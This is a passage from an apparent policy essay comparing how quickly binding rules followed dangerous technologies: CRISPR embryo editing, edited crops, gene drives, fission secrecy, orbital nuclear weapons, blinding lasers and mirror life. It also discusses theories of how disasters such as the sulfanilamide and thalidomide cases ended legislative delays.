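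The convention has no inspectors, and neither the United States nor China belongs to it. UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, tried to write rules with wider reach in the 1990s. Schennach says it soon became clear that member states would not accept a binding treaty, and they adopted a declaration instead.

### The summit and the spending bill of 2015

In March 2015 two groups of scientists warned about using CRISPR in embryos. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier, who chaired an industry body called the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and four colleagues asked researchers not to edit human embryos at all. A week later, a group writing in *Science* strongly discouraged, for the time being, any attempt to make edited babies. The group included Doudna, as well as Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

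They had heard rumours of an experiment that appeared in print that April. Junjiu Huang's group in Guangzhou, China, had used CRISPR on 86 human embryos that could not have developed into babies, trying to correct the gene behind a blood disorder. The Cas9 enzyme cut the gene in 28 of the 54 embryos the group tested, and only four contained the replacement sequence. Some embryos also had cuts in the wrong places. The Genetic Literacy Project, which tracks gene-editing rules, lists this as the first use of CRISPR in a human embryo.

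In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. They supported continued laboratory research and did not ask for a legal ban.

Two weeks later the United States adopted a stronger restriction. An American company needs an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can test an unapproved treatment on people. A clause in the spending bill signed on 18 December 2015 forbids the FDA to use its money to review an application for that exemption if the research involves an embryo with a heritable modification (Cohen and Adashi, 2016, *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*). The FDA must also treat the application as never received, so a company cannot wait for the review deadline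 to pass and then begin. The ban closely followed the summit, as Business Insider noted in *Congress just put a massive roadblock*, but the summit cannot have prompted it, because a House committee had put the language in its own bill that June.

The clause blocks clinical trials regardless of who funds them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). That makes it much broader than the funding conditions on recombinant DNA or DNA synthesis. It does not stop a company from editing embryos in the laboratory with private money. It also lapses unless Congress renews it with each year's budget. Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* reported that a House subcommittee left the clause out of a draft in 2019 and that the full committee restored it on 4 June. The clause was still in place in September 2026.

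### He Jiankui and Chinese law

On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Because their father carried HIV, he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent a father from passing on HIV, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for very little medical benefit.

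Chinese rules already prohibited what he did. Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) finds the prohibition in two places:

- Ethics guidelines from 2003 let scientists edit embryos for research and keep them for up to 14 days, but not implant them in a person or animal. The guidelines carried no penalties.
- A health ministry measure, in force since August 2001, required fertility clinics to follow technical standards that ruled out genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. A medical institution that broke the measure faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,300, and the staff responsible could face administrative punishment.

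China technically had a binding rule before CRISPR existed, though its fine was trivial compared with the cost of the experiment. The criminal code did not mention gene-edited babies, so in December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. That offence covers people who practise without a doctor's licence, as He did. A licensed fertility doctor who did the same work might have been harder to convict.

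China closed that gap by amending its criminal law. The legislature adopted the amendment on 26 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021. It is now a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* The maximum sentence is seven years, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* (2020).

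This offence came 8.7 years after the 2012 paper and 2.3 years after He's announcement. The longer lag is the right one for comparing CRISPR with other technologies. The shorter one is a better measure of how fast the Chinese government moved, since it had little reason before November 2018 to think that its existing ban would fail. Luck may have shortened even that lag, because the amendment covered many unrelated crimes and the offence didn't need a separate bill. NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People’s Republic of China* also lists the amendment under a special programme of public health legislation that the legislature drew up after COVID-19 began.

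Japan took much longer to respond to the same scandal. It already prohibited the practice, but without penalties. In 2019, a government council proposed considering a law, according to Gazeta.ru's *Япония введет уголовную ответственность за создание «дизайнерских детей»* (2026). Parliament passed one on 17 July 2026 that punishes implanting an edited embryo with up to ten years in prison, as Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reported. Scientists may still do basic research, but they must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting. The ban takes effect on 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026). That is 8.7 years after He's announcement. I suspect the existing prohibition and the lack of a domestic case made the matter seem less urgent.

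### Companies and calls for a moratorium

In March 2019 scientists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing (Genetic Literacy Project, *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). On 27 May 2025 three organisations went further and asked for a ten-year moratorium, stronger national bans, and limits on access to the necessary equipment (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies that hoped to make embryo editing normal (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Two of their supporters, Smith and Hunt, did so again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026).

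At least three American startups had shown interest in embryo editing by 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of the founders, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases. Tie told NPR that she hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the FDA ban (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

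The groups behind the moratorium mostly represent people who develop treatments for existing patients. A ten-year pause would do little harm to their business, but a second scandal could damage it. Scientists outside those groups share their safety concerns, though. An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, so a test on a few cells can miss a mistake in the rest. NPR reports that most scientists still think it is too early to use edited embryos to produce babies, though newer methods are more accurate than the one He Jiankui used.

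Few couples have a medical need for embryo editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a harmful gene can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implant one without it. Schennach points out that doctors would have to test edited embryos anyway, because editing never works every time. But testing doesn't help everyone. One couple who donated embryos to Origin got only one healthy embryo from repeated rounds of IVF, and the pregnancy ended in miscarriage.

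People can also get around a national ban by going abroad. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, told NPR that she worries about "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules. Schennach cites a 2020 survey in which 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly allowed them. The survey counted guidelines as well as laws, so these prohibitions offer less protection than 75 legal bans would.

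### Edited crops in the European Union

The EU has regulated the release of genetically modified organisms since 1990, and a 2001 directive had replaced the original law by the time CRISPR arrived. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which means changing an organism's own DNA without adding DNA from elsewhere. Crop breeders had done this for decades by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals and keeping the few useful mutants. A CRISPR edit that switches off one gene is also mutagenesis, so breeders hoped the exemption would cover it.

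On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops were not exempt from the EU's existing rules on genetically modified organisms. The judges limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record, which excluded techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the rules were adopted in 2001. The ruling allowed edited crops but required the same risk assessment, authorisation and labelling as for plants with a gene from another species.

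The court's reading has some support, since a precise cut can still have unexpected effects and CRISPR lets a breeder make many changes much faster than radiation does. Those are reasons to examine some edited plants closely, but after the ruling the law required a full assessment of every edited plant while exempting irradiated ones that might carry thousands of unknown mutations.

The European Parliament approved a lighter regulation on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation* (Shaw, 2026) describes the two categories it creates. Plants that could in principle have come from conventional breeding will be treated like conventional plants once officials have verified them. All others stay under the old law, as does any plant edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce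 its own insecticide.

The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so breeders cannot use it before the middle of 2028, ten years after the ruling. England inherited the same EU law and moved faster after Brexit, passing an act in March 2023 that took effect for plants in November 2025. These delays do not count as a governance lag, because a binding rule covered edited crops throughout.

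### Gene drives

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive carries the instructions for CRISPR along with the chosen gene, cuts the matching chromosome and gets the cell to copy the gene onto it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the gene. Two biologists in California reported this in fruit flies in March 2015. Researchers hope to use gene drives to wipe out or alter the mosquitoes that spread malaria. An effective drive could also spread through a whole species and would be hard to recall.

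Older law covers gene drives but fits them poorly. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms in force since September 2003, requires an exporter to get the importing country's agreement before the first shipment of organisms for release. That requirement does not apply to mosquitoes that cross a border on their own. If a release in one country is likely to spread to another and do harm there, the protocol only requires the first government to notify and consult its neighbour.

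In November 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the protocol's parent treaty, adopted a decision on gene drives. It calls on governments to consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment, with safeguards in place and, where appropriate, after seeking the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities it might affect. Campaigners had wanted a moratorium, but the decision did not impose one, and it has no penalties. In 2024 the protocol's members added voluntary guidance on assessing the risks. The United States, where much of the research takes place, has joined neither treaty.

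### Why some old laws fitted better

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention forbids deliberate genetic changes to a person's descendants, whatever tool is used, so it covered CRISPR without amendment. The EU's crop law depended on the breeder's method and didn't make clear how to classify a new one, so judges had to decide. The chemical weapons treaty's general purpose criterion works more like Article 13.

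A rule about results can also remain in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. If embryo editing becomes safe, Article 13 will still forbid it. Schennach wants that, because he objects to heritable editing in principle. But someone who objects only to the present risks would then see Article 13 much as plant breeders saw the 2018 ruling.

### The dates on the common clocks

| Clock | Event | Years from June 2012 |
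|---|---|---|
| First binding treaty on embryos | Oviedo Convention in force, 1 December 1999 | −12.6 |
| First demonstration | Doudna and Charpentier's paper, 28 June 2012 | 0 |
| First warning about CRISPR in embryos | Lanphier and colleagues in *Nature*, 12 March 2015 | 2.7 |
| First restraint aimed at CRISPR | *Science* article discouraging edited babies, 19 March 2015 | 2.7 |
| US block on embryo trials | Spending bill signed, 18 December 2015 | 3.5 |
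| Chinese criminal ban | Amendment in force, 1 March 2021 | 8.7 |
| Japanese criminal ban | Due in force, 24 July 2027 | 15.1 |
| Full regime for embryos | None | Over 14, still open |
| EU law on modified crops | Deadline for national laws, 23 October 1991 | −20.7 |
| Lighter EU rules on edited crops | Parliament's approval, 17 June 2026 | 14.0 |
| Treaty covering gene-drive organisms | Cartagena Protocol in force, 11 September 2003 | −8.8 |
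| Treaty decision on gene drives | Non-binding, November 2018 | 6.4 |

The 2012 experiment took place in a test tube, with no human cells. Counting instead from Huang's embryo paper of April 2015 would shorten the Chinese lag to 5.9 years and put the American ban eight months after the paper.

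## Has any dangerous technology been governed before it was demonstrated?

A few dangerous technologies were governed before they were demonstrated, but the early rules were not always effective. Governments signed the Hague Declaration on gas shells almost 16 years before the gas attack at Ypres, and armies then used gas for the rest of the First World War. The Oviedo Convention covered edited embryos long before CRISPR, but neither China nor the United States has joined it. An early rule works only if it binds people or countries that might want the technology and still holds once they can build it.

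### Keeping fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a particle breaks up an atom and releases two more particles, which can break up two more atoms, and so on. This was more than five years before chemists in Berlin split uranium. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilárd patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

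News of uranium fission reached Szilárd in New York in January 1939. Physicists now needed to know whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the answer was yes. He also promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

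Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilárd's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to delay Columbia's own papers. On 31 March Szilárd and his friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Several leading British and American physicists agreed to the plan.

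Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, blames a single letter published in the *Physical Review*. Weart, who used private papers and interviews, finds several reasons. The French doubted that everyone would honour a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They feared losing credit for their discoveries and, with it, the money to develop nuclear power. A news report also wrongly suggested that Americans had already published the key result. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

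The second attempt to keep sensitive fission research out of journals succeeded. In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the *Physical Review* published a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, used his position to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. He promised authors that they would eventually get credit with the original date. Within a few weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission without a government order.

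By then Columbia had already withheld one important result, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. Later in 1940, German physicists reached the opposite conclusion and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That caution is warranted because the German project had other troubles too. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

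Breit's system began five years before Trinity and physicists followed it, but it was voluntary and restricted publication, not research. Several of the physicists who kept the secret went on to help build the bomb. Secrecy may have slowed Germany, but it did not prevent the development of nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaging several satellites. The two countries therefore had the main parts of an orbital weapon, although neither had stationed one in space.

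In September 1960, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, provided that compliance could be verified. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed only after they dropped that condition. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding on its members when it took effect on 10 October 1967. Article IV forbids them to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. The treaty provides no way to inspect a satellite in orbit.

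The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit bound the United States and the Soviet Union, the only two countries that could then have broken it, but they gave up little. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, is hard to maintain and might come down by accident. Missiles on land and in submarines were more effective, and Article IV allows them to pass through space on the way to a target.

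The Soviet Union soon came close to breaking the treaty. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union was testing a missile that entered a low orbit and braked before completing a full circuit. Such a missile could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. McNamara said the missile did not violate the treaty, because it did not complete an orbit and carried no nuclear warhead in the tests. The Soviet Union kept a small force of these missiles until the early 1980s.

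No country is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the ban on doing so looks less secure than it did. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, but that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

### Blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. A laser can also blind, because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), American companies began developing laser weapons in the mid-1970s, first for helicopters and later for vehicles and individual soldiers.

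In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the proposal failed partly because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, and most participants at the last one favoured a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which members can add rules on particular weapons.

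Opponents argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him, and that blindness was no worse than other battlefield injuries. The ICRC brought in doctors and psychiatrists to compare war injuries, and publicised the severe depression that sudden blindness causes. It also warned that a weapon the size of a rifle would spread quickly and that soldiers had no effective protection against it. Its brochure showed men blinded by gas in the First World War.

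By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed it outright. But the weapons were close to production. That spring Norinco, a Chinese state company, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser that could blind a person a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch (1995) reported that the American government approved a contract for 50 prototypes on 31 August 1995.

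The next day William Perry, the defence secretary, announced that his department would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch had published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress had written to Perry in July. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the army to stop the rifle-laser programme. Eight days later governments adopted the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which entered into force on 30 July 1998. China and Russia had joined by the end of 1999, but the United States did not join until 2009.

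The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare with any weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban on a particular type of laser. According to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a campaign against autonomous weapons, this narrower scope allowed many major military powers to agree. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took "specifically" to mean that blinding had to be the weapon's only purpose, which would have repeated the "sole object" mistake of 1899. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators added that a laser is also banned if blinding is just one of its combat functions.

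The protocol has other gaps. It does not ban production, because four governments objected that a production ban would require inspections. It also does not cover blindness caused by legitimate uses such as aiming lasers at optical equipment, which could blind a soldier looking through binoculars. In November 1995 an American army lawyer argued that the ban covered only mass blinding, not attacks on individuals. Perry rejected that reading the following May.

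The protocol banned blinding laser weapons before they were mass-produced, but probably not before they were first demonstrated. Doswald-Beck calls it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle, which is roughly right. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that the US Army sent two prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relates an ICRC account of an American soldier in that war who lost the sight of one eye after a flash from an Iraqi bunker, though it is unclear whether the flash came from a weapon or a rangefinder.

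### Mirror life

Nobody has yet made a mirror organism, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems and many of the organisms that keep bacteria in check recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might cause severe infections and ecological damage if it escaped. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that they thought the capability was "at least a decade away" and that several of them had once regarded making mirror organisms as a long-term goal. They called for a moratorium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

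The first binding rule followed 19 months later, in a footnote to a U.S. Government policy of July 2026. The policy bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more harmful, and according to the footnote, this "includes creation of mirror organisms." Because the policy prohibits only work that could seriously harm society, a scientist who rejects the warning might argue that it does not cover a mirror cell too weak to live outside the laboratory. The policy does not define "mirror organism." The footnote mentions only creating organisms, so work on mirror molecules, some of which might make useful drugs, can apparently continue. Like the rest of the policy, the ban does not stop a privately funded laboratory.

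No other government appears to have gone this far. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) records a discussion among experts and states that it is not policy. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) is also only advice. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of scientific curiosity.

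A rule on mirror life may be useless if it arrives after the first demonstration. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report in which the research organisation RAND argues that the first mirror organism may be impossible to contain. The American rule is early enough, but it will not really be tested until a laboratory is able to make such an organism. A UN scientific advisory board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, found in March 2026 that scientists had already built several of the basic parts.

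### Do early bans work only when nobody wants the weapon?

A sceptic could attribute most of these results to weak demand. The superpowers had better ways to deliver a bomb than from orbit, and few scientists now see much use for a mirror bacterium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. According to Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out*, even two microbiologists who have long defended gain-of-function research oppose making mirror organisms. Early rules on technologies that armies came to want did badly. In 1899 governments at The Hague also banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907, when aircraft looked more promising, Germany and France declined to renew the ban. Four years later, Italian airmen were dropping bombs on Libya.

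One reply is that demand for a weapon looks weak partly because the ban came before anyone had a budget for it or had trained soldiers to use it. Blinding lasers are the best evidence. The US Army had spent two decades on laser weapons, and Laser Focus World counted about a dozen American projects and proposals when the ban came. If production had started a few years earlier, the army would have had equipment to defend and the manufacturers would have had sales to lose. The warning about mirror life seems to have reduced demand, since some of the people who gave it had wanted to make such organisms.

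The conference that banned blinding lasers offers a rough test of whether a weapon is easier to ban before armies hold it in large numbers. Governments had called the conference mainly to tighten the rules on landmines. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch campaigned on both weapons, and landmines got far more public attention. But armies already held landmines in large numbers, and the landmine talks broke down in Vienna. Most countries joined a complete ban on anti-personnel mines later in the decade, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

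The landmine talks support both arguments, because armies wanted landmines partly because they were useful and partly because they already had them. On balance, the sceptic is right that no early ban described here stopped a major power from getting a weapon it considered essential. But demand for a weapon can change, and officials can cancel 50 prototypes much more easily than they can give up a weapon their army relies on.

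### What the successful bans had in common

The bans on orbital weapons, blinding lasers and mirror organisms each cover one specific thing, so governments could agree to them without giving up missiles, rangefinders or mirror-image drugs. None of the three required anyone to scrap much they had already paid for. But precise wording also makes a ban easier to evade, as the Soviet missile showed.

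Advocates mattered most where governments were indifferent. Sweden raised blinding lasers repeatedly for nine years, and without its pressure the landmine conference would not have left room for a new protocol. The existing forum also helped, because nobody had to persuade governments to call a separate conference. Similarly, officials added the footnote on mirror organisms to a policy they were already writing on gain-of-function research. Breit had a committee and the cooperation of journal editors, which Szilárd lacked in 1939 when he had only letters and telegrams. But the war helped Breit at least as much. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

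Three bans are too few to show which of these features is necessary. The Hague Declaration also had a specific target and a forum, and it required states to give up little, but it failed.

### The dates on the common clocks

| Clock | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Blinding lasers | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Eisenhower's proposal, September 1960 (a loose fit) | Swedish and Swiss proposal, 1986 | Article in *Science*, December 2024 |
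| First restraint | UN resolution, October 1963 | US policy, 1 September 1995 | The same scientists' call for a moratorium |
| First demonstration | None known | Norinco's laser on sale, spring 1995 | None |
| First binding rule | Outer Space Treaty in force, 10 October 1967 | Protocol in force, 30 July 1998 | US funding ban, 20 July 2026 |
| Full regime | None | None | None |
| Governance lag | Negative, length unknown | About 3 years | Negative, length unknown |

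The lag for lasers would be about seven years if counted from when prototypes were sent to the Gulf War. A funding condition for mirror life came 1.6 years after the first warning, compared with 2.8 years for recombinant DNA.

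## Do disasters end governance lags?

A disaster is most likely to end a governance lag when somebody has already drafted a rule and opponents are holding it up. The United States got its drug laws of 1938 and 1962 this way. Other disasters, including an anthrax leak from a Soviet military plant and a flu pandemic that probably began with human error, led to no new binding rule.

A disaster can shorten either part of a lag: the waiting time before decision-makers take up the matter, or the response time from then until there is a binding rule. Response time usually starts when a bill is introduced or formal talks begin. A long waiting time suggests that decision-makers were not paying attention, and a long response time suggests that they could not agree.

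### Three theories of timing

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published the best-known theory in 1984. He built on a 1972 paper that described organisations as places where problems and solutions circulate separately, with "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026).

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, sometimes years earlier. The politics stream covers elections, interest groups and what politicians take to be the public mood. A new rule becomes likely in a "policy window", when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political support coincide. People who have spent years on a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs,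 then try to present it as the answer to the current problem.

On this theory, the wait may be long, but the response should be quick if a proposal is ready. Specialists may have to write the proposal in advance, because attention often moves elsewhere before officials can develop one from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Most windows close without a major change. The theory is also loose enough that, once a law has passed, anyone can call the preceding months a window. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) acknowledges complaints that researchers do not define or measure the theory's terms consistently.

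Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem, and Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals a possible future harm, mainly to one place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He added "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) argues that any policy change must come soon, while the press and public are still concerned with the disaster and the recovery.

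Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. A legislature can debate only a few subjects at once, so it leaves most to small communities of specialists. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. It lasts as long as outsiders accept its picture of the subject. Civil nuclear power, for example, was associated with economic progress until opponents linked it to danger. When outsiders stop accepting the picture, they get involved, each change encourages others, and policy shifts quickly.

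Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, compare policy change to dropping grains of sand on a pile until it slides. A burst of change can follow one large shock or a series of small events, so the theory predicts long waits but not when they will end. It also predicts that institutions created in a burst will outlast the public's interest, which makes mistakes in the first rule hard to correct.

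### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Birkland's *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His clearest contrast is between earthquakes and hurricanes. His lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005) connected six American earthquakes between 1925 and 1994 with changes in policy. He could find only one hurricane that had influenced state policy as much, Andrew, which devastated the area south of Miami in 1992. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but did not create an equivalent for windstorms until 2004.

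Birkland thinks the main difference between earthquakes and hurricanes was that a large professional community pressed for a national earthquake programme. Large earthquakes also struck California repeatedly, which gave officials there many chances to learn. Nobody could predict an earthquake, and this made people more afraid. Engineers could reduce earthquake damage by strengthening buildings, whereas reducing hurricane damage depended more on restricting where people could build, which was generally unpopular.

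Even when disasters led to new laws, the delay varied widely. California passed a law on safer school buildings in the same year as the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. The national earthquake law came 13 years after the Alaska earthquake of 1964, one of several that led to it. DeLeo and colleagues report that a single event seldom creates an opportunity to change policy and that experience usually has to build up first. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did break a long deadlock in Congress, which passed a major law on oil pollution the next year. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because opposing groups compete to define the problem.

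### Two drug disasters and two stalled bills

Under the American drug law of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. In 1933 the FDA recommended replacing the law, and a senator introduced a bill that June. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress still had not passed it.

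That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in poisonous diethylene glycol. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. President Roosevelt signed the new law about eight months later.

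In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver introduced another drug bill, mainly because he thought medicines were too expensive. Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company had sold since 1957, was causing severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, yet senators were still weakening Kefauver's bill the following June. On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story, and the bill became law within three months.

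| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bill introduced | June 1933 | April 1961 |
| Disaster became major news in the United States | October 1937 | July 1962 |
| Law signed | 25 June 1938 | 10 October 1962 |
| Time from bill to news | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Time from news to law | 8 months | 3 months |
| Response time | 5.0 years | 1.5 years |

Both disasters came after Congress had taken up the subject, so they shortened the time Congress took to act but not the time before it started considering the issue. Nobody can say how much time they saved. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* says it is doubtful that anyone can estimate how long the 1938 law would have taken without public support, or know whether it would have passed at all.

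Neither bill was a ready-made response to the disaster that got it passed. According to an FDA history, the outcry over sulfanilamide reshaped the drug provisions of the 1938 law, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The 1962 amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. Kefauver's main proposals on prices did not become law. Roughly as Kingdon's theory predicts, people with a proposal attached it to a problem it only partly fitted.

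### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, just after the attacks of 11 September, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. American law already required laboratories that shipped certain dangerous pathogens to register, but not laboratories that only kept them. Congress had ordered those rules in 1996, after a man with extremist links bought plague bacteria by mail.

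President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 22 days after officials announced the first anthrax case. The act made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification, and it barred some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from holding pathogens on a government list. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register those pathogens and the government to check the people who handled them. Congress could move quickly because it was extending an existing list and an existing registration scheme. The anthrax letters were only part of the reason for the new rules, since officials were already writing the PATRIOT Act in response to 11 September.

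The letters had no such effect on international rules. In July 2001 the United States had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It did not reconsider after the letters, and in December it tried to end the negotiations.

### Two disasters that changed little

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in northern China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. H1N1 had not circulated among people for 20 years, and the new virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950. A virus spreading naturally would have changed much more, so this one had probably spent the intervening years in a freezer. A laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial might have released it, but nobody has proved either. A common estimate is that it killed about 700,000 people.

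To most people, the 1977 flu looked like ordinary flu. It mainly affected those under about 26, who had never been exposed to the virus, and families who lost someone had no reason to suspect that it came from a laboratory. Flu researchers also relied on Chinese and Soviet colleagues for samples and had little to gain from accusing them. The World Health Organization published a laboratory safety manual in 1983, but following it was voluntary.

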